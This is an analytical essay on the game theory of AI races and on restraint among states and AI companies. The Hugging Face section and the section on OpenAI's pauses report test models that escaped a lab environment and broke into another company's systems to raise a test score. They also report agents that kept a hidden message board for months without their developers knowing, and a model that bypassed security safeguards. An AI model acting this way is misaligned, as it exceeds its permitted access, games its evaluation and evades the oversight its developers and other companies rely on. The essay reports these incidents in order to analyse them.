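Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, examine a similar choice in more detail. Their model has two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. Control is never lost if the winner paused, but if the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that control fails and both states suffer.

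A safe victory is worth 1. Losing safely to the other state is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs each state C. If s is a state's chance of keeping control after winning, and s′ is the other state's, its average payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. In the version where a lead strongly affects who wins, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The formula gives the following payoffs for three values of C:

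| What the states do | Loss of control costs 1 | Costs 5 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| This state pauses and the other races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

If the harm from a loss of control is set at 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause. At 10, pausing is always better. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, in which the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to pause. At 5, for example, pausing is better if each state puts that chance above about 20 per cent.

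A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, racing is always the better choice only when C is below about 0.8, and pausing is always the better choice when C is above 5.9. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a state gains less by racing if a lead does not settle the result.

A gap between the states can undermine restraint. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both paused, and C is 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The rival does better by racing, which raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The weaker state can race without being reckless, because it has less to lose from a race that it would probably lose anyway.

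The value of C therefore decides most cases. Since a safe defeat is worth 0 when W is 1, a government that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as human extinction would set C at 0 and race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but a government can sign a declaration or set up an institute without giving up anything in the race. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

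The model leaves out other states and domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder, and that election cycles could push leaders towards short-term choices.

### Restraint and opposition are different problems

Both games model whether states would refrain from building a dangerous AI. The incentives are different when states must decide whether to fight one that is already gaining power. In a trust dilemma, a state has more reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. But when an AI has escaped and one government can shut it down, a state has less reason to act if it expects another to do so. More trust would therefore help to prevent a race but could make buck-passing worse.

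Once copies of the AI had spread to many countries, the problem would again look more like the trust dilemma. Removing them everywhere is a weakest-link good, so a government would be more willing to act if it were confident that others would too.

States can also prepare together without confronting anyone. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if restrictions on development fail, because the research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. Each state might leave the research to the other, but each also wants its own AI systems to obey it, so each has a reason to fund some of the research.

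### Could middle powers act without the superpowers?

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement that could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict trade in goods and services that matter for AI, and tighten the restrictions as the agreement came to cover more of the world economy. The superpowers would eventually gain more by joining than by staying out.

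Some middle powers have considerable influence over AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential parts. But each country that joined a coalition would have to give up sales, and a country that refused to join might pick up its customers. Members would also risk punishment from a superpower on which many of them depend for defence. This fear of abandonment would be strongest in countries such as Japan and South Korea.

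An embargo would do little against an AI already running on installed chips. Middle powers could do more by preparing to remove copies of it from their own data centres and by sharing warnings. These measures would cost much less than an embargo, and no superpower would have an obvious reason to object to them.

### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China took a first step towards such cooperation in September 2026. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, noted that the announcement gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information the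 two sides would share.

The United States and China use different names for their AI talks. The Americans call them the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that the United Nations should have a central role. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, which are something close to a rising AI.

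In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing the direct channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news service Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The experts VOA interviewed expected little more than a notification system. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed.

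The channel could help in the first hours of an incident. In RAND's Robot Insurgency tabletop exercise, players take the roles of senior American officials responding to cyberattacks of uncertain origin. A government in that position would prepare to retaliate if it suspected China, but would want China's help if it suspected an escaped AI. A quick message from Beijing could prevent a serious mistake, but only if Washington believed it.

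The channel might also encourage waiting. If the host said it had the situation under control, the other government would have a reason to do nothing, as Britain did when it received assurances about the French army. The host would have an interest in saying this even if it had doubts. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what a notification must contain and what the recipient would then do. They have not announced an agreement on either.

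### Buck-passing, disbelief or ambition

There is little evidence so far that the United States or China is passing the buck. Neither government has publicly said it is counting on another state to stop a rising AI.

The pursuit of advantage explains American policy better. The Trump administration has said it intends to achieve "global AI dominance", and, as Rendall and colleagues note, it cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. Yet his government has loosened export controls on advanced chips to China, which is hard to explain if it thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the other.

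Disbelief could explain that inconsistency. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. This would make them less likely to launch a preventive war, but also less likely to prepare for an AI that escaped. Bessent's remarks show that some officials take the possibility more seriously, although talking about it has so far required very little of the government.

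China's intentions are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that its government is racing to superintelligence, and they say that American companies with an interest in the matter have done much to promote the idea that it is. Roussel and colleagues mention a critic of a moratorium who points to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, which its chief executive announced with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weaker evidence of China's intentions than a government plan would be, but the government could probably stop Alibaba if it objected.

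Buck-passing seems more likely among states that have no leading AI companies. They can argue with some reason that only the United States or China can stop the most advanced systems, and they would benefit if either did. But many may be staying out because they lack the means to do more or do not yet believe in the danger. A better test of buck-passing would be whether they prepare to find and remove an AI on their own machines, which they could do without anyone's permission.

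## AI companies and the cost of acting first

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend). If the delay prevents a disaster, it protects everyone, including the people who own and run OpenAI, Google and Meta. But only Anthropic loses the time, and its rivals can use it to catch up or move ahead.

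Competition pushes companies to prevent some kinds of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. A company that fixed this problem could sell to banks that now hesitate to rely on AI. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, because customers cannot tell whether a company prevented one or was lucky.

Trout adds that safety research consists mostly of ideas, which rivals can use once others have paid for them. AI companies also share a reputation, so a careless company benefits from the trust that careful ones have earned, and a disaster on the scale of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage them all. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding such problems, but his reasoning about shared benefits is standard economics.

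### How the level of risk changes the game

Several AI companies are now pursuing recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the decision to start this process as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r. The table shows one player's payoff for the three levels of risk that Conitzer considers.

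| What the players do | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Both start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only the other player starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

At the lowest level of risk, each player does better by starting, no matter what the other does, and both are happy with the result. At the middle level, each still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At the highest level, starting hurts whoever does it, so a sensible player holds back even if its rival goes ahead.

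Starting always changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, so a player starts if r is below 1. If r is above 0.5, two players would be better off if both held back, so the dilemma exists when r is between 0.5 and 1. With six companies, the range is wider. Each process harms all six, but the company that starts it counts only the harm to itself, so the dilemma begins at an r of about 0.17.

The result changes if self-improving AI is dangerous either in everybody's hands or in nobody's, so that a second process makes a disaster no more likely. With an r of 1.5, each player gets −0.5 if both start. A player that holds back while the other starts gets −1.5, because it suffers the same damage without the benefit. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. Conitzer calls this a stag hunt, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma between states.

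Conitzer compares AI companies to two tenants of a duplex who both like candles. The house may contain materials so flammable that one lit candle would burn it all down. Neither tenant would take that risk if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is lighting candles anyway, going without them does not save the house. Conitzer finds it crazy that both would end up lighting candles, but suggests that people could drift into it. The tenants might have lit tiny, harmless candles for years and kept the habit when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies are likewise used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems.

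Each tenant is better off holding back if the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/r, where r is the expected damage divided by the benefit. At an r of 1.5 that chance must be above 67 per cent, but if the expected damage is ten times the benefit, 10 per cent is enough. Conitzer thinks that the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, a player should hold back whatever its rival does once r exceeded 2. The argument that others will build it anyway is therefore stronger when one shared flaw would make every company's system dangerous than when each company's system brings a separate risk.

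### When each company expects its rival to deploy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. The system is worth V, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D.

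The player that deploys first expects to gain πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other expects −(1 − π)D, since the disaster would harm it too. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The table shows the minimum value at which deploying the system makes sense by each of three standards.

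| Loss to each player in a disaster | To beat the rival to it | To expect a gain from deploying | To expect a gain for both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

With a possible loss of 100 and a system worth 30, the first player expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20. Each would therefore rush to deploy, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

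The risk cancels out in Tan's model because he compares deploying first with letting the other player deploy an equally risky system, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. He defends this by saying that he is modelling a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose work he discusses, modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can last if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, and which one applies in practice depends on whether a company can still believe that its rivals might wait.

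Tan also considers a company that thinks its system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its chance of success at 80 per cent and the rival's at 70, and it would lose 100 units in a disaster, being first is worth an extra 10 units. In the example this covers the whole cost of deployment, so the company would rush to deploy even a system with almost no commercial value. The more it fears a disaster, the faster it races. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having justified their companies' work this way. If every company believes its system is the safest, most of them must be wrong.

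### Making the first company pay

The disaster cancels out because both players suffer it equally. Tan proposes making whoever deploys first risk a loss that the other does not share. A regulator would require the company to deposit collateral in advance, for instance in an independent escrow account. The company would forfeit the money if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. A penalty imposed only after a catastrophe would be useless, because there might be nobody left to collect it.

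He calculates that the collateral should be 2D, since a disaster costs each of the two players D. In the example that is 200 units, which raises the value at which a company deploys from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for the pair. His formula assumes that the company loses the collateral only if the system proves unsafe, which happens 20 per cent of the time. However, his description implies that the company loses it whenever it deploys without a certificate, in which case 40 units would have the same effect.

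Tan concedes that no company or government could post enough collateral to cover the ruin of the world. He thinks the rule would work best for smaller disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and that even partial collateral would make companies more cautious. But a company that expected to dominate every rival might be willing to forfeit its collateral. Tan therefore also suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of 40 per cent would delay deployment as much as the full collateral.

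Ordinary lawsuits work only if the company can pay. Trout considered a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, that small developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could only if investors gave them more money. His figures are from 2025 and are already dated. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

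Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning will be just as large. The events of 2026 are a first, rough test of that prediction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's test models escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and broke into another company's internal systems, CNN reported. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the company was Hugging Face and the models were trying to score higher on an internal OpenAI test.

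According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that its systems had been broken into, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it some days earlier. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the agents had also shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

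Hugging Face bore the first burden, the same one any company faces when it finds an intruder in its systems. OpenAI later lost training time. Other laboratories contributed nothing to the containment, and could learn from the published reports what to look for in their own systems.

The models of waiting assume that potential balancers know about the threat but hesitate because of the burden of acting. In July, the company best placed to stop the agents did not know about the threat for about a week, and the company that did know could not switch them off. This was a failure of monitoring, which buck-passing doesn't explain.

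### OpenAI's pauses and the threat of lawsuits

OpenAI then restrained itself several times. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models. According to Business Standard, the company said this hurt its competitive position. Later that month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

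A company that left the whole burden of safety to others would have done none of this, and neither would the players in Tan's model. But the pauses are weaker evidence about buck-passing than they seem, because only OpenAI could stop its own training runs, so it could not leave that to another company. Slowing the whole industry is a better test, because each laboratory can hope that the others will slow down while it continues.

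The threat of liability could explain much of OpenAI's behaviour. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and anxious customers. After July, OpenAI would have struggled to claim that another break-in was unforeseeable. All three of its decisions reduced the risk of harm to identifiable outsiders who could sue. This restraint benefits OpenAI directly and protects everyone else as a side effect, much as Portugal's army served Portugal's own interests and incidentally helped NATO.

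Fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from real concern, since both would lead a company to pause after a break-in. Restraint that no court is likely to demand would be better evidence of concern. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to this, because Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable, and nobody could have sued it for failing to wait.

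The November delay was limited, though. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that from then on the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Fudan University summarises a report on pausing AI development, which concluded that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and verify that the others had done so. If each company promises to pause only when it has a clear lead, none will pause when they are level, even if all of them would like to.

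### Who asked whom to act

On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories did not commit their employers to using the tools.

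Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, even at a cost. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading startups could in theory have slowed down at any time. They attribute the reliance on joint action to competition, pressure for profit and a White House that doesn't want to lose its lead over China. OpenAI did give something up on its own by putting off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety.

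President Trump said a smart president was all it took to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on superintelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that his officials met the six on 3 December to agree on dates for milestones. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027, but none of these milestones requires anybody to slow down.

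The table sets each request beside what the people making it had done or promised themselves.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What they asked for | What they did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employees, July | The American government | Tools for slowing AI development | Signed the letter |
| Amodei, September | Other companies and governments | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | Promised to admit evaluators to Anthropic |
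| Trump, September | Six technology companies | Auditors, internal controls and board committees | Set up a task force |
| Amodei, November | Congress | Compulsory audits and limits on self-improvement | Delayed Anthropic's next model |
| Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, November | The AI industry | Common standards and a limit on how far AI may surpass people | Promised to publish a measure of their models' ability |

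Almost everyone asked somebody else to act, which looks like buck-passing. However, a company that asks Congress for a law will have to obey it too, so it is offering to share the burden. It is more like a fishmonger who proposes that the ten shops on his street split a lawyer's bill equally than one who leaves the bill to his neighbours.

A law can still favour the company that asks for it. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view. Amodei's delay is also weak evidence against it, since a company that only wanted to hamper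 its rivals would have had no reason to restrain itself first.

### Unwilling or unconvinced

A company that presses ahead may be unwilling to make sacrifices for everyone's safety, or it may think the danger is small. In Conitzer's game, an observer can't tell which from the choice alone, because a player starts whether it puts the risk, r, at 0.25 or 0.75. A binding offer of mutual restraint would distinguish the two cases. A player that puts r at 0.75 would accept, since it prefers 0 to −0.5, while one that puts r at 0.25 would refuse, because it expects to gain 0.5 if both go ahead.

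By this test, Amodei and Altman sound like people who fear the danger but are unwilling to bear the whole burden of reducing it. Amodei wants Congress to force every company to comply, and OpenAI says that common standards would stop careful companies losing out to reckless ones. But companies give up little by supporting an agreement when there is none to sign. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what government should do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

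Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems less convinced. On the day that his chief scientist signed the employees' letter, he complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports. In August he wrote that it was important to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. In September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. Meta was thus willing to delay a model on its own but showed no interest in a joint agreement. One would expect this of a company that worries about particular faults in its products and much less about AI in general.

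Even people who agree that the danger is grave may disagree about what it is. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group on when it would make sense to begin recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list of conditions. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

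Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, others a system that ran its own factories and robots, and others a system whose thinking people could no longer follow. A company worried about hacking might consider it safe to resume work after six months of security repairs, but one worried about AI that people can't understand would not.

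The remedies differ too. Companies that fear the danger but will not act alone need assurance that others will act as well, while companies that do not fear it need evidence of it. A pledge that requires the second group to sign will fail until they have that evidence.

### "We will if you will"

A conditional pledge commits a company to act only if others do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player that promises to hold back whatever the other does gets −0.75 if the other goes ahead. A player that promises to hold back only if the other does gets 0 if the other agrees and −0.5 if it doesn't, which is what it would get without a pledge. Signing therefore can't leave it worse off, provided that it can tell whether the other has kept its word. The conditional pledge also prevents free riding, since the other player benefits from its rival's restraint only if it holds back too.

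Anthropic and OpenAI have tried something like this on a small scale. In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. This may have worked because admitting evaluators costs much less than halting training.

With more companies, somebody has to decide how many must sign before the pledge takes effect. Suppose there are six companies, each gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and every such process causes 0.3 damage to each company. The following payoffs extend Conitzer's game and do not come from his paper.

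| Companies that hold back | Payoff to each company that holds back | Payoff to each company that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| All 6 | 0 | – |

A group of three companies would lose by holding back together, while a group of four would gain a little. If the pledge took effect with four signatures, each company would prefer to be one of the two that didn't sign, because those two would do much better. If it required all six, nobody could free ride, and every company that shared these estimates would sign. But a single unconvinced company, such as Meta if it sees little danger, could then block the agreement.

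One reason to ask Congress for a law is that it would avoid the veto. Amodei's proposals would let a regulator ban dangerous releases. The regulator could also stop companies from using a much more powerful new model to improve its successors, initially for 60 to 90 days. But an American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so a conditional pledge would still be needed between countries.

### Checking that others have kept their word

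A conditional pledge fails if companies cannot see what the others are doing. Companies could check one another's large training runs, as Katzke and Futerman suggest for states. A promise not to use a finished model for certain kinds of research is much harder to verify. An engineer might use the model to fix a security flaw or to design its successor, and outsiders would see the same machines running in either case. Evaluators with an employee's access could tell the difference, which makes them more useful here than auditors who visit once a year.

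The companies would also need a common measure. OpenAI suggests limiting how far AI may surpass people, with a new set of safeguards before each step. It proposes measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A company close to a limit would have an incentive to choose the method that made its model appear further from it.

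Tan warns that good verification could also make the end of a race more dangerous. A company that sees its rival is years from success can slow down and work on safety, but if the rival is weeks away, the company may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. He recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize, so that the company in second place has less reason to panic. AI companies have not offered one another anything like this.

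### Bound to one member's mistake

Companies, like states, could also agree to stop together whenever one of them lost control of a system. They would then not have to argue during an emergency about who should stop first. But under such an agreement, OpenAI's mistake in July would have halted work at Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose systems had nothing to do with it.

False alarms would make an agreement to halt together expensive. If each of six companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of raising one in a given year, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one needless joint halt. A company that was behind might welcome an alarm, because it would lose less by stopping than the leader would. The agreement would depend on companies reporting real incidents, but it could lead a company to hide one, because a report would cost all its competitors money and make the company unpopular.

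A short automatic halt would reduce these problems. The companies might stop only their most capable systems for a few days, and continue the halt only if independent evaluators confirmed the danger. A company whose carelessness caused a halt could compensate the others, but it would owe nothing for an honest false alarm, since penalizing honest reports would discourage reporting.

The shared reputation that Trout describes already ties the companies together to some extent. If one company's AI caused a disaster, customers and governments would probably turn against all of them, whether or not they had signed an agreement. A joint trigger would at least let the careful companies act beforehand to limit the damage from a careless one.
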